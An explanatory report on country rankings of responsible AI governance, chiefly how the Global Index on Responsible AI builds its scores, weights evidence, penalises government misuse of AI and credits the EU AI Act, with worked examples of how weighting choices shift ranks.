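# Indices ranking countries on responsible AI and what they actually measure

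## What a country index is and how it turns policy into a number

A country index combines many measurements, called indicators, into a single score for each country. An indicator might record whether a government has published an AI strategy, or what share of the country's electricity comes from low-carbon sources. Most index makers group related indicators into pillars, score each pillar, and combine those scores into an overall score. They usually publish the result as a ranking. Such indices have long existed for competitiveness and innovation, and over the past decade several organisations have built them for artificial intelligence.

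The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which covers 135 countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) names its main funders as Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. Both countries also appear in the ranking. The center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists Google and Meta as partners on other research. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that works with governments on AI, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks 195 countries and credits no outside funder (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an independent research group, sorts 90 countries into five tiers, according to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* by its director, Rotenberg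 (2026). A consortium of Chinese research institutions produces the AGILE Index, which covers more than 40 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an index covering 174 countries and the news company Tortoise Media has one covering 83, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a paper that compares existing indices.

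### Responsibility, readiness and capacity

These indices have similar names but measure at least three different things. Responsible governance means that a government protects people from harm by AI and respects their rights when it uses AI itself. AI readiness is a government's or economy's ability to adopt AI and benefit from it. AI capacity is the strength of a country's AI research, industry and investment.

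*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) groups the indices roughly by what they measure: the Tortoise index measures capacity, the Oxford Insights and IMF indices measure readiness or preparedness, and CAIDP's index is among those concerned with governance and values. The difference matters when quoting a rank. The United States comes first in the Oxford Insights index, which mainly assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, but 27th in the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI).

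These categories overlap in their indicators. Oxford Insights includes a governance pillar in its readiness score, and GIRAI gives 30% of its weight to background conditions such as the price of a mobile phone. The word "readiness" can also mean almost the opposite of what it usually does. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses the "governance readiness" of 24 countries, meaning their preparedness for the risks of the most capable AI systems, and cautions against reading the assessment as a ranking.

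### How an index maker builds the score

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, several of which are statistical checks.

The builder of an index begins by defining the concept to be measured, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Gross domestic product is based on half a century of theory about what to count and how to weigh it. Newer concepts lack such theory, and the OECD warns that indices in emerging policy areas may be very subjective. Responsible AI is newer than any of the areas the OECD was referring to.

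The index's builders then choose indicators, which should match the definition. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products (an output) but not research spending (an input), because a country can spend heavily and invent little. In practice, builders often settle for a proxy, a stand-in for something they cannot observe directly.

The next step is to collect the evidence. Some indicators come from existing statistics. For others, researchers read documents and code what they find. GIRAI's network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators assessed about 68,000 data points from public sources. Where data are missing, the builder either drops the country or estimates the value, often from similar countries. When auditors recomputed GIRAI without its estimates, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten places or more.

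The raw figures are in different units, so the builder converts them to a common scale. A frequent method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

The builder then multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the countries by the total.

A hypothetical index scores three countries on two indicators: the number of AI policies a government has published and the number of AI systems its officials inspected in a year. One version gives policies 70% of the weight and inspections 30%, and the other swaps the weights.

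| Country | Policies | Policy score | Inspections | Inspection score | Index, 70/30 | Index, 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 (1st) | 30 (3rd) |
| B | 8 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 54 (2nd) | 46 (2nd) |
| C | 2 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 30 (3rd) | 70 (1st) |

Nothing about the three countries differs between the last two columns, yet the order reverses. With equal weights all three would score exactly 50.

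The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. A weighted sum lets a country offset a zero on one indicator with a high score on another. If the builder instead uses a geometric average, which for two scores is the square root of their product, A and C both fall to 0 and B ranks first with 49.

Even the choice of countries can change the order. If a fourth country, D, is added with 2 policies and 250 inspections, and the weights stay at 30/70, C's 50 inspections are worth only 20 points on the common scale. C's total drops from 70 to 14, behind A on 30 and B on about 24. C therefore falls from first place to last, although its own policies and inspections haven't changed. The OECD has this problem in mind when it cautions that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks.

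There is no theory for setting the weights in a responsible AI index. GIRAI's weights come from an exercise in which the project's core team divided 100 points among the pillars of the first edition. Adeleke and colleagues report an audit that tested how much such choices matter by recomputing the 2026 ranking under fifteen combinations of scale and weights. After setting aside each country's best and worst results, the audit found that Norway always ranked first, while South Africa, officially 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. Across the audit's simpler models, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places, so a gap of a few places in the middle of the table means very little.

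Statisticians have argued for decades over whether to combine indicators into a single score. Some believe the score captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policymakers. Others would publish only the separate indicators because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. The OECD does not take a side. It treats an index as a way to start a discussion and asks above all that builders disclose their choices.

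### Five levels of evidence

Even a well-built index can rest on weak evidence about what a government does. That evidence can be sorted into five levels, and Canada has an example of each.

1. A stated policy is a strategy, principle or guideline that carries no penalty for anyone who ignores it. In 2025 Canada released an AI strategy for its federal public service.
2. A binding rule has legal force. Canada's federal privacy law, known as PIPEDA, binds companies that handle personal data. A bill to regulate AI directly, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, failed in Parliament and so never reached this level.
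3. Implementation is evidence that the government has acted on a policy or rule, with a programme, an office or a budget. Canada maintains a Privacy Commissioner to oversee its privacy law.
4. Enforcement is the use of a binding rule against someone, by inspection, order, fine or prohibition. The Commissioner, as Rotenberg notes, has investigated OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.
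5. Effect is a change in what AI developers or users do. In July 2020, with the investigation still open, Clearview AI told the Canadian authorities that it would stop offering its service in the country.

A country need not reach the levels in order. Canada's privacy law is older than any AI strategy, and an index that counted only documents with "AI" in the title would miss the Clearview case. A country can also publish a strategy on a ministry's website and go years without reaching a higher level.

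Evidence gets scarcer towards the top of the scale. Adams and colleagues use the word "framework" for any law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline on AI, and 126 of the 135 governments in their study show some commitment. Where an active framework covers a topic, it is binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. Across all these cases, they found evidence of implementation in 55%. On enforcement, GIRAI records whether a framework is enforceable, meaning binding, rather than whether anyone has enforced it. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether the measures work or how AI systems affect people's rights.

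Other assessments show the same pattern. The World Internet Conference found most of its 24 countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Evidence of what policies change is probably scarce partly because it is harder to gather. A researcher can confirm in an afternoon that a strategy exists, but showing that a law changed a company's behaviour requires some idea of what the company would have done without it.

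### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. A mathematics exam made up of long, difficult word problems partly tests reading, so a pupil's mark is a less valid measure of mathematical ability. The same problem can affect any indicator in an index.

A country's GIRAI score depends partly on the share of its electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. This indicator fits the index's definition of responsible AI, which includes AI's environmental impact. But a country with plenty of hydropower gains points whatever its government does about AI. When the auditors removed indicators one at a time, removing this one changed the ranking most, though the shifts totalled only 34 places across 135 countries.

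A more general threat to validity is that a country's score may depend on how much researchers can see. The World Economic Forum reports that countries which publish their AI governance data score markedly higher on the AGILE Index's measures of institutional maturity, and concludes that transparency drives progress. It may, but the finding alone would look the same if researchers gave more credit where they found more documents. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own index. Iida and colleagues believe that China's rank of 8th understates its readiness, partly because outsiders can see so little of what its government is doing.

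An indicator can also become less valid once people start to care about the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Suppose that at first only governments that take AI seriously write a strategy, so having one is a fair sign of seriousness. An index then awards points for strategies, and governments that want a better rank begin to write them. Scores on the indicator rise everywhere, but governments take AI no more seriously than before. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming.

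Something like the first stage of this is visible in the GIRAI figures, where 126 of 135 governments can show a commitment, so having one no longer tells them apart. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, argues in a foreword to the index that the pressure to turn commitments into protection may fade at that point, because recognition starts to substitute for remedy. He adds that an index that only counted frameworks would have endorsed the illusion.

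Index makers generally want governments to respond to their scores. Iida and colleagues present their index as a source of practical recommendations and invite governments to send in evidence for the next edition. A government that hires inspectors to climb a ranking is making a real change, so responding to a score isn't necessarily gaming it. How easily a government can game an indicator depends largely on the level of evidence the indicator requires. A few officials can write a strategy in a few months without committing to anything, whereas a fine requires a law, and the fined company will probably appeal.

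## The Global Index on Responsible AI: how laws, strategies and programmes are scored

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) draws mainly on three of the five levels of evidence: stated policies, binding rules and implementation. The Global Center on AI Governance has published two editions. The first came out in 2024 and covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). IDRC funded that edition together with the Canadian foreign ministry and the United States Agency for International Development, with support from France. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024) lists as its first takeaway that AI governance does not translate into responsible AI. Yet that edition recorded little more about a law or strategy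 than whether it existed and whether it was binding.

The second edition covers implementation in more depth. The Global Center on AI Governance planned to launch it in July 2026, alongside the UN Global Dialogue on AI. The East-West Management Institute and ten regional research hubs joined the project, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI*, a page by AI4D, the programme that funds the index. The Inter-American Development Bank contributed some money in addition to the Canadian and British grants.

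Scores from the two editions are not comparable because the rules changed so much. A country's GIRAI score may have risen since 2024 only because of the new rules. The index's builders compare simpler facts across editions, such as whether a country has a binding framework on a given topic.

### Who gathers the evidence

The research team hired one local expert in each of the 135 countries, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's press release *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Each expert looked for public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025 and answered a survey of up to 382 questions. They read laws and policies in the original languages, answered in English, and archived the web pages they relied on.

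A country coordinator or regional supervisor then checked the work for gaps. A global reviewer assessed the evidence and coding, and could return a questionnaire more than once. Finally, a central team compared answers across countries. These checks should catch misread laws and grading that is more generous than other researchers', but they can't recover evidence that a government never published.

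The researchers assessed 376 frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations. A government initiative is a programme, project, institution or activity that a government runs, funds or orders. It can put a framework into practice or exist without one.

Governments had no say in whether their country took part. The center covered countries where it had partners and could recruit a suitable researcher, which left out Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Russia and Iran, among others. Norway therefore ranked first among 135 countries that did not include most of its Nordic neighbours.

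### From documents to points

The 2026 edition has 38 indicators. Seventeen cover AI policy, five cover civil society, and fifteen cover "enabling conditions", which are background facts about a country such as the rule of law. The last indicator covers government misuse of AI and works as a penalty.

Each of the seventeen policy indicators covers a topic, such as children's rights, AI literacy, safety and security, or public procurement. A country can earn up to 22 points on each topic, 16 for frameworks and 6 for initiatives.

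The type of document accounts for up to 12 of the 16 framework points. A binding law earns 12, a non-binding strategy 10, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. The other four points come from qualities worth up to one point each:

- Scope: the framework applies across sectors rather than to one sector.
- Consultation: the government consulted outside groups while drafting it.
- Operation: the framework provides for its own execution. For a strategy, researchers look for a responsible body, a plan, a budget and monitoring. For a law, they look only for the body and the monitoring.
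- Coverage: the framework deals with the three or four specific issues that GIRAI lists under the topic.

Guidelines and drafts cannot earn the points for consultation and operation, so their maximum is lower.

A framework then loses 10% of its points if it exempts defence and security. It loses half its points if it is the country's only framework on the topic and reaches only part of its intended audience, for example state bodies but not companies.

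Each initiative earns a country 2 points, and at most three initiatives count. The country's score on that topic is its total points divided by 22 and multiplied by 100.

To get from topics to a final score, the builder sorts the indicators into five dimensions. The first is inclusion and diversity, the second ethics and sustainability, and the third labour and skills. The fourth deals with trust and safety, and the fifth with AI use in public service. Within each dimension, AI policy has 60% of the weight, civil society 10% and enabling conditions 30%. The five dimensions count equally. The whole calculation comes down to this:

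final score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × misuse multiplier

The multiplier is 1 for a country with no documented misuse.

### How much a binding law counts

The table applies the scoring rules to one topic. Every framework in it earns full marks for the qualities it can be scored on, so the differences in score come from the type of document, the defence exemption and the number of initiatives.

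| Measures on one topic | Framework points | Initiative points | Total (of 22) | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law, three initiatives | 16 | 6 | 22 | 100 |
| Non-binding strategy, three initiatives | 14 | 6 | 20 | 91 |
| Binding law, no initiatives | 16 | 0 | 16 | 73 |
| Guideline, three initiatives | 9 | 6 | 15 | 68 |
| Binding law with a defence exemption, no initiatives | 14.4 | 0 | 14.4 | 65 |
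| Non-binding strategy, no initiatives | 14 | 0 | 14 | 64 |
| No framework, three initiatives | 0 | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| Draft law, no initiatives | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |

A binding law scores 2 points more than a non-binding strategy, out of 22. One programme also earns 2 points, so a country with a strategy and one programme ties with a country that has a law and no programme. With three programmes, the country with the strategy scores clearly higher. Part of the 2-point gap between laws and strategies reflects GIRAI's ranking of laws above strategies as a type of document. A binding strategy scores only 1 point more than a non-binding one.

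Replacing non-binding strategies with binding laws has a modest effect on a country's overall score. If a country had a full-marks, non-binding strategy on all seventeen topics and replaced every one with a binding law, its policy score would rise by 9 points and its overall score by about 5.5. In the middle of the 2026 table, that is roughly the distance between 76th place and 64th. Few parliaments have passed even one law on AI, so passing seventeen would be a huge legislative effort.

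This design is reasonable in that a strategy with a budget and working programmes may protect people, while a law that nobody applies does not. The second edition is designed to give credit for action, and a country with three programmes has shown more of it than a country with none. But its measure of action is weak because GIRAI counts initiatives without weighing them, so an independent oversight body and a training course each earn 2 points.

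Training is the most common way governments put a framework into practice. Adams and colleagues found 691 activities that implement a framework, across 104 countries. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops, whereas 28 had an independent oversight body, 23 had a standards or certification scheme and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Adams and colleagues warn that training is short-term and no substitute for lasting institutions, but the scoring formula does not distinguish between the two. The examples of evidence that researchers could accept include regulatory sandboxes, awareness campaigns, audits and oversight bodies, but not fines, orders or bans.

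In September 2025 Peru issued a decree with binding rules on 13 of the 17 topics, the widest such coverage in the Global South. The decree prohibits some manipulative uses of AI and requires human rights impact assessments for high-risk systems. Peru's policy score is still only 48. Under this scoring, a country with 13 laws and no programmes could score at most 58, even with full marks for those laws. Brazil, which Adams and colleagues praise for backing its strategies and plans with programmes, scores 69. Peru also had almost no time to implement its rules, because the period for evidence closed three weeks after the decree appeared in the official gazette.

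Adding a framework can also lower a country's score, because GIRAI averages two frameworks on the same topic, on the assumption that they complement each other. Suppose a country has a full-marks binding law, worth 16 points, and its regulator publishes a guideline on how to comply, worth 9. The average is 12.5, and the country loses 16 points on the 100-point topic scale. It would need two new initiatives to make up the loss. The same guideline raises the score if the country's only law covers state bodies and not companies. GIRAI halves the score of a partial framework when it is the only one, so that law alone earns 8 points. With the guideline added, the halving no longer applies and the country gets 12.5.

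Most of a framework's points depend on the kind of document the government has issued, and the document's content has little effect on the score. Coverage of the listed issues is worth one point out of 22, so a law that covers half of them scores only half a point less than one that covers them all.

### Civil society and background conditions

In four of the five dimensions, the civil society score depends on what non-governmental organisations do, such as lobbying, litigation, research and monitoring. Researchers record up to six initiatives per dimension and note how many topics each one contributes to. A dimension with only one initiative gets a quarter of the points it would otherwise get. In the fifth dimension, AI use in public service, the score depends on whether the government consults civil society and gives it a continuing role.

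This pillar gets only 10% of the weight in GIRAI because its influence on policy is considered indirect and its data less reliable. The weights ultimately rest on an assumption carried over from the first edition, which the index doesn't test, that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI outcomes.

The fifteen enabling conditions come from other organisations' datasets. They include the World Bank's measure of the rule of law, a UN agency's cybersecurity index, the gender gap in mobile internet use and a score for peacefulness. None is specific to AI, but it makes sense to include them because, for example, a right to challenge an automated decision is of little use where courts don't work.

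The enabling conditions affect the scores more than their 30% weight suggests. The index scales most of them so that the best country gets 100 and the worst gets 0. On policy, 100 means a perfect result, which few countries approach, so policy scores are much lower on average. Before any penalty, the average country has about 36 points, with about 17 from policy, 2 from civil society and 17 from enabling conditions. Nearly half of a typical score is therefore not directly about AI. Countries still differ more on policy, which contributes between 0 and 46 points, than on enabling conditions, which contribute between 4 and 28.

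As a result, two countries can rank next to each other for different reasons. Nigeria is 38th and New Zealand 39th, both with about 46 points, but Nigeria scores 51 on policy and 42 on enabling conditions, while New Zealand scores 30 on policy and 84 on enabling conditions. Nigeria has far more AI policy and New Zealand has stronger institutions, a difference that the ranks alone don't show.

Kosovo is a more extreme case. It scores zero on AI policy and 3 on civil society but ranks 103rd out of 135, one place above Tajikistan, which has a policy score of 11. Almost all of Kosovo's points come from enabling conditions, where seven of the fifteen indicator values are estimates because Kosovo had no data for them.

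### The penalty for government misuse

GIRAI reduces a country's score if researchers find credible public evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. The categories draw on the EU AI Act's list of unacceptable uses and include mass biometric surveillance, misuse in policing and criminal justice, social scoring, discriminatory public services, and AI weapons or the use of AI in armed conflict. Researchers record at most one case per category. For a country with 60 points before the penalty, the reductions are as follows.

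| Categories with a documented case | Multiplier | Final score | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.96 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 55.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 54.0 | 0.6 |

Each additional category lowers a country's score by less than the one before, and categories after the fourth don't lower it at all. Scale doesn't affect the deduction, so a nationwide facial recognition network counts the same as a system in one city if researchers judge both unacceptable.

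The penalty is also proportional, so governments that score well on everything else lose the most points. Spain and Myanmar each have one category on record, but Spain loses 2.6 points and Myanmar loses half a point.

Good policies can fully make up for misuse, although the penalty was added to prevent this. Suppose the country with 60 points and one documented category of misuse, such as mass biometric surveillance, has nothing in place on AI literacy. If it publishes a non-binding AI literacy strategy that earns full marks, its score before the penalty rises to about 62.5. Multiplying by 0.96 brings that down to about 60, which is what the country would have scored with neither the strategy nor the penalty.

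The penalty changes ranks near the top of the table, where scores are close. The Netherlands has the highest score before the penalty, 77.2, but the maximum reduction lowers it to 69.5 and fifth place. Without the penalty, France would also rank just ahead of Norway, with 75.6 points to Norway's 75.3. Norway has no documented misuse, so its score is not reduced.

Adams and colleagues concede that the indicator may not reflect how widespread or severe the misuse is, and that a government engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well. They say the index is meant to track commitments and progress, and promise to keep refining the method.

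### Why open countries may have more misuse on record

The researchers documented misuse of AI in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Fourteen of these countries rank in the top thirty, and only four rank in the bottom thirty.

One explanation is that richer governments use more AI and so have more opportunities to misuse it. Another is that misuse is easier to discover in some countries than in others. A case enters the index only if there is credible public evidence of it. Governments publicize their AI strategies but rarely their surveillance, so the evidence usually comes from a journalist, a court, an auditor or a campaign group that was able to publish it safely.

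A clean record in GIRAI may mean that a government has behaved well, that it has hardly any AI, or that nobody was able to investigate. Adams and colleagues name the Netherlands, Canada and Colombia as three notable examples of government openness about algorithms. The Netherlands has a public register of the algorithms its authorities use, a binding law on access to government information, and a procedure for assessing how an algorithm affects fundamental rights. It also has the maximum penalty for documented misuse. Turkmenistan, one of the most closed states in the world, has no documented misuse and no penalty, but this does not show that its government treats its citizens better.

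Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more transparent countries may be subject to "detection bias", and that places with little civil society or access to information may have unreported cases. They reply that the 35 countries are diverse enough to show that researchers can collect such evidence. The list includes China, Belarus, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, so the search isn't confined to democracies, but finding one case in a closed country is easier than finding all of them. In the published scores, Saudi Arabia and Myanmar have one category each, while the Netherlands has at least four.

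The effect on incentives is mixed. A government risks losing points if it reveals a harmful system, and can avoid that risk by hiding the system. But public disclosure of government algorithms is one of the seventeen policy topics, and full marks on it add 4 points to the overall score, more than a country with 60 points loses for the first category of misuse. Most governments would therefore still score higher by being open.

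### How far the ranks move under other methods

The audit of the 2026 edition used a tool developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to recalculate the ranking in 47 ways. South Africa's range of 48th to 79th comes from the fifteen simplest. Forty-two of the 47 use every combination of seven methods for putting the indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights and two methods for combining the pillars. The other five work from ranks or head-to-head comparisons, and ignore the size of the differences between countries or most of the index's structure.

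Changing the scale affected the ranking least. Changing the weights affected it more, and replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one produced one of the largest departures from the official ranking. A geometric average lowers the scores of countries with uneven results, which are common in GIRAI because many countries score zero on at least one measure. In the fifteen simplest versions, about a third of the countries stayed within five places of their official rank. The top and bottom of the table were the most stable.

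The official rank is often near one end of a country's range:

| Country | Official rank | Range in the simpler versions | Policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 | 47 | 38 | 92 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 | 51 | 33 | 49 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 | 33 | 67 | 63 |
| Ethiopia | 73 | 69–91 | 34 | 1 | 37 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 | 11 | 44 | 63 |

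The pillar scores explain much of this. Ukraine has the highest civil society score of all 135 countries, and South Africa's is four times its own policy score, so both benefit when policy has less weight. Ethiopia does worse, because it has some policy but almost no recorded civil society activity. South Africa, where the index is based, could plausibly rank in the top fifty or in the bottom half on the same data, depending on the weights.

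The auditors called the index reliable and statistically coherent but found some redundancy. Scores on fairness and non-discrimination track the ethics and sustainability dimension so closely (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match) that the indicator could have had a lower weight and environmental impact a higher one. GIRAI's team kept the weights equal because that is simpler to explain. The published conclusion is that the movement in the middle of the table is a reason to collect better data on civil society, so that this pillar can have more weight in future, rather than a weakness of the index.

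That is a fair reading of what an audit like this can test, which is whether other reasonable ways of combining the same underlying scores would give a similar ranking. The audit does not test the scores themselves, and in all 47 versions a workshop still earns as much credit as an oversight body.

### What the 2026 edition found

The average score is about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. Thirty-one countries have no adopted framework on any of the seventeen topics.

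Where a framework covers a topic, 55% of cases overall count as implemented, with 66% in the North and 45% in the South. One initiative is enough for a case to count, so the rate is a poor measure of how thorough the implementation is. For example, a ministry that publishes an AI strategy and holds one workshop counts as having implemented it. The rate can also understate implementation, because some governments run programmes without publicising them.

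Frameworks in the Global South are still mostly voluntary, with 78% of cases non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. In the North, the index counts the EU AI Act as a binding law for each of the 21 EU member states it covers. Globally, about three quarters of the frameworks that governments approved during the study period are non-binding.

The topics that governments choose follow a pattern. They are readier to prepare people for AI than to restrict it, and readier to make rules for others than for themselves:

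| Topic | Share of countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability of AI systems | 58% |
| Reskilling and upskilling workers | 53% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| Misinformation and violence involving AI | 36% |
| Protection of workers | 29% |
| Environmental impact | 27% |
| Public procurement of AI | 26% |
| Disclosure of the government's own algorithms | 18% |

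Transparency is the most common topic for frameworks, but in 60% of the countries with a transparency framework, researchers found no evidence that the government had put it into practice.

African governments show the same imbalance in implementation. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, they have implemented 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. The rates differ because a training programme needs teachers and a budget, while a rule on fairness or human oversight needs an authority that can inspect systems and overrule whoever runs them. Only six of the 39 African countries in the index score above the world average.

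In one of the report's forewords, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme cautions against reading low implementation scores simply as a lack of ambition. He points to missing infrastructure, money, technical staff and bargaining power with technology companies. If he is right, GIRAI partly measures state capacity, and a poor country can rank low even if its government is trying hard.

### The authors' case for measuring frameworks

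GIRAI does not assess the effectiveness of policies, individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. A country whose government has the right documents and programmes can therefore rank high regardless of how its companies behave.

Adams and colleagues nevertheless argue for measuring them. Without measurement, they say, responsible AI remains abstract and debate is limited to what governments say about themselves. Campaigners can use a public record of commitments to hold governments to account, funders can see where institutions are missing, and ministries can see what other countries have tried. They also argue that most research on AI governance has concentrated on Europe and North America, leaving no comparable evidence on much of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East. An index that required proof of effectiveness would probably have little to report from those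 regions for years.

This is a good argument for the dataset but a weaker one for the ranking, and the report itself hardly relies on the scores. It presents most findings as plain counts because converting evidence into scores involves many choices that readers may not be able to follow. In the report's example of children's rights, the average score of 28 points is less informative than the fact that only 55 countries have a framework on the subject. A campaigner can use that kind of fact to ask a minister for a specific law. A country's rank is less useful for this because it combines the country's laws with other factors, such as the price of mobile phones.

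## The EU AI Act in the scores: a law counted before it is fully enforced

The European Union's AI Act counts towards the GIRAI score of every EU member state in the index. The EU adopted it in June 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Separate rules cover companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

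Adams and colleagues accept the Act as equivalent to a national framework. It is probably the main binding AI law for most member states, since few European countries have passed one of their own, according to the consultancy Oxera (2026). The top ten countries in the Global Center on AI Governance's ranking are all European. Eight belong to the EU: Italy, Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia. The other two are Norway, in first place, and the United Kingdom, in seventh.

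### What applied when the evidence period ended

The Act applies in stages, and GIRAI's researchers stopped collecting evidence partway through them. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and include changes made by the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What happens | Original date, if later postponed |
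|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply, as does a duty to promote AI literacy among staff | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on builders of general-purpose models apply; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties | |
| 30 September 2025 | GIRAI's evidence period ends | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply; enforcement begins for all rules already in application | |
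| 2 December 2026 | A new ban applies to AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 |

By 30 September 2025, the bans had applied for almost eight months and the duties on model builders for two months. According to the Commission, enforcement of both starts in August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect.

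The high-risk rules cover decisions that can do a person lasting damage, such as who gets a job, a loan or a visa. The omnibus delayed these rules, taking effect six days before the first of them were due to apply. Its recitals attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EU lawmakers thus acknowledged that some member states were not ready to supervise the law almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities.

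A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some systems may never be covered. Systems for public authorities face a separate rule. The omnibus strengthened the Act elsewhere by adding the ban on sexual deepfakes and giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for more of the systems built on general-purpose models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

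### How the scoring treats rules that do not apply yet

GIRAI's researchers record many features of a framework, but not when its duties start to apply or whether anyone has enforced them.

The index's seventeen policy topics include human oversight and impact assessments. The Act's main provisions on both are part of its high-risk rules, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, more than two years after the evidence period ended. Under the scoring rules, these provisions still earn the same credit as duties that already apply.

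That credit can be substantial. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so GIRAI's 10% deduction should apply, and a country can earn at most 14.4 of the 22 points on a topic from the Act. For a country with no other measures, this would add about 2 points each to the overall score through human oversight and impact assessments, which together is more than the 3.3 points between Norway in first place and Ireland in third.

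Every member state in the index can get credit for the Act, so it does little to explain why Italy ranks above Ireland. It mainly raises EU countries' scores relative to those of non-EU countries whose laws are still drafts. A country one vote away from passing an identical law would earn at most 3 points on each topic.

GIRAI awards a law the full point for operation if it provides for supervisory bodies and monitoring, even if those bodies do not exist yet. The Act provides for both, so a member state that missed the deadline for naming its authority could get the same point as one that met it.

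An index needs a cut-off date, because scores from 135 researchers working to different dates would not be comparable. The 2026 edition therefore takes no account of the omnibus, which became law ten months after that date. But the cut-off does not explain why GIRAI gives full credit to duties that were always due to start later. The Act has listed its starting dates since it was published in July 2024, and researchers could have recorded them with one extra question. GIRAI already distinguishes drafts from adopted laws in a similar way.

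### Norway: first place without the Act

The European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement extends much EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but a law applies through the agreement only once the parties add it. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, reproduces a December 2024 government note about the AI Act on its page *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. According to the note, the Act also needs the Norwegian parliament's consent, and its law enforcement provisions in principle fall outside the EEA Agreement.

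Norway completed none of these steps during GIRAI's evidence period. No Norwegian law directly regulated AI, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, although laws written for other purposes covered part of it. The government published a draft AI law on 30 June 2025. Public consultation closed on 30 September, according to the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Norway's new AI Act*, and GIRAI's evidence period ended the same day.

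The Act is still not in force in Norway. The government missed its target of late summer 2026 and now hopes to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027, according to *Asset Management*, a guide by the Norwegian law firm BAHR. The firm thinks the law is unlikely to take effect before mid-2027. The Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement, according to a government note of 12 November 2026 in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

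Adams and colleagues do not explain in their methodology which frameworks they credited to Norway, but its total score of about 75 rules out some possibilities. Even with the highest score of any country on both civil society and enabling conditions, Norway would get only about 35 points from those two pillars. The other 40 must come from AI policy, which requires a policy score of at least about 65. A draft law with three government programmes earns at most 41 on a topic, so Norway must have received credit for adopted frameworks on many topics.

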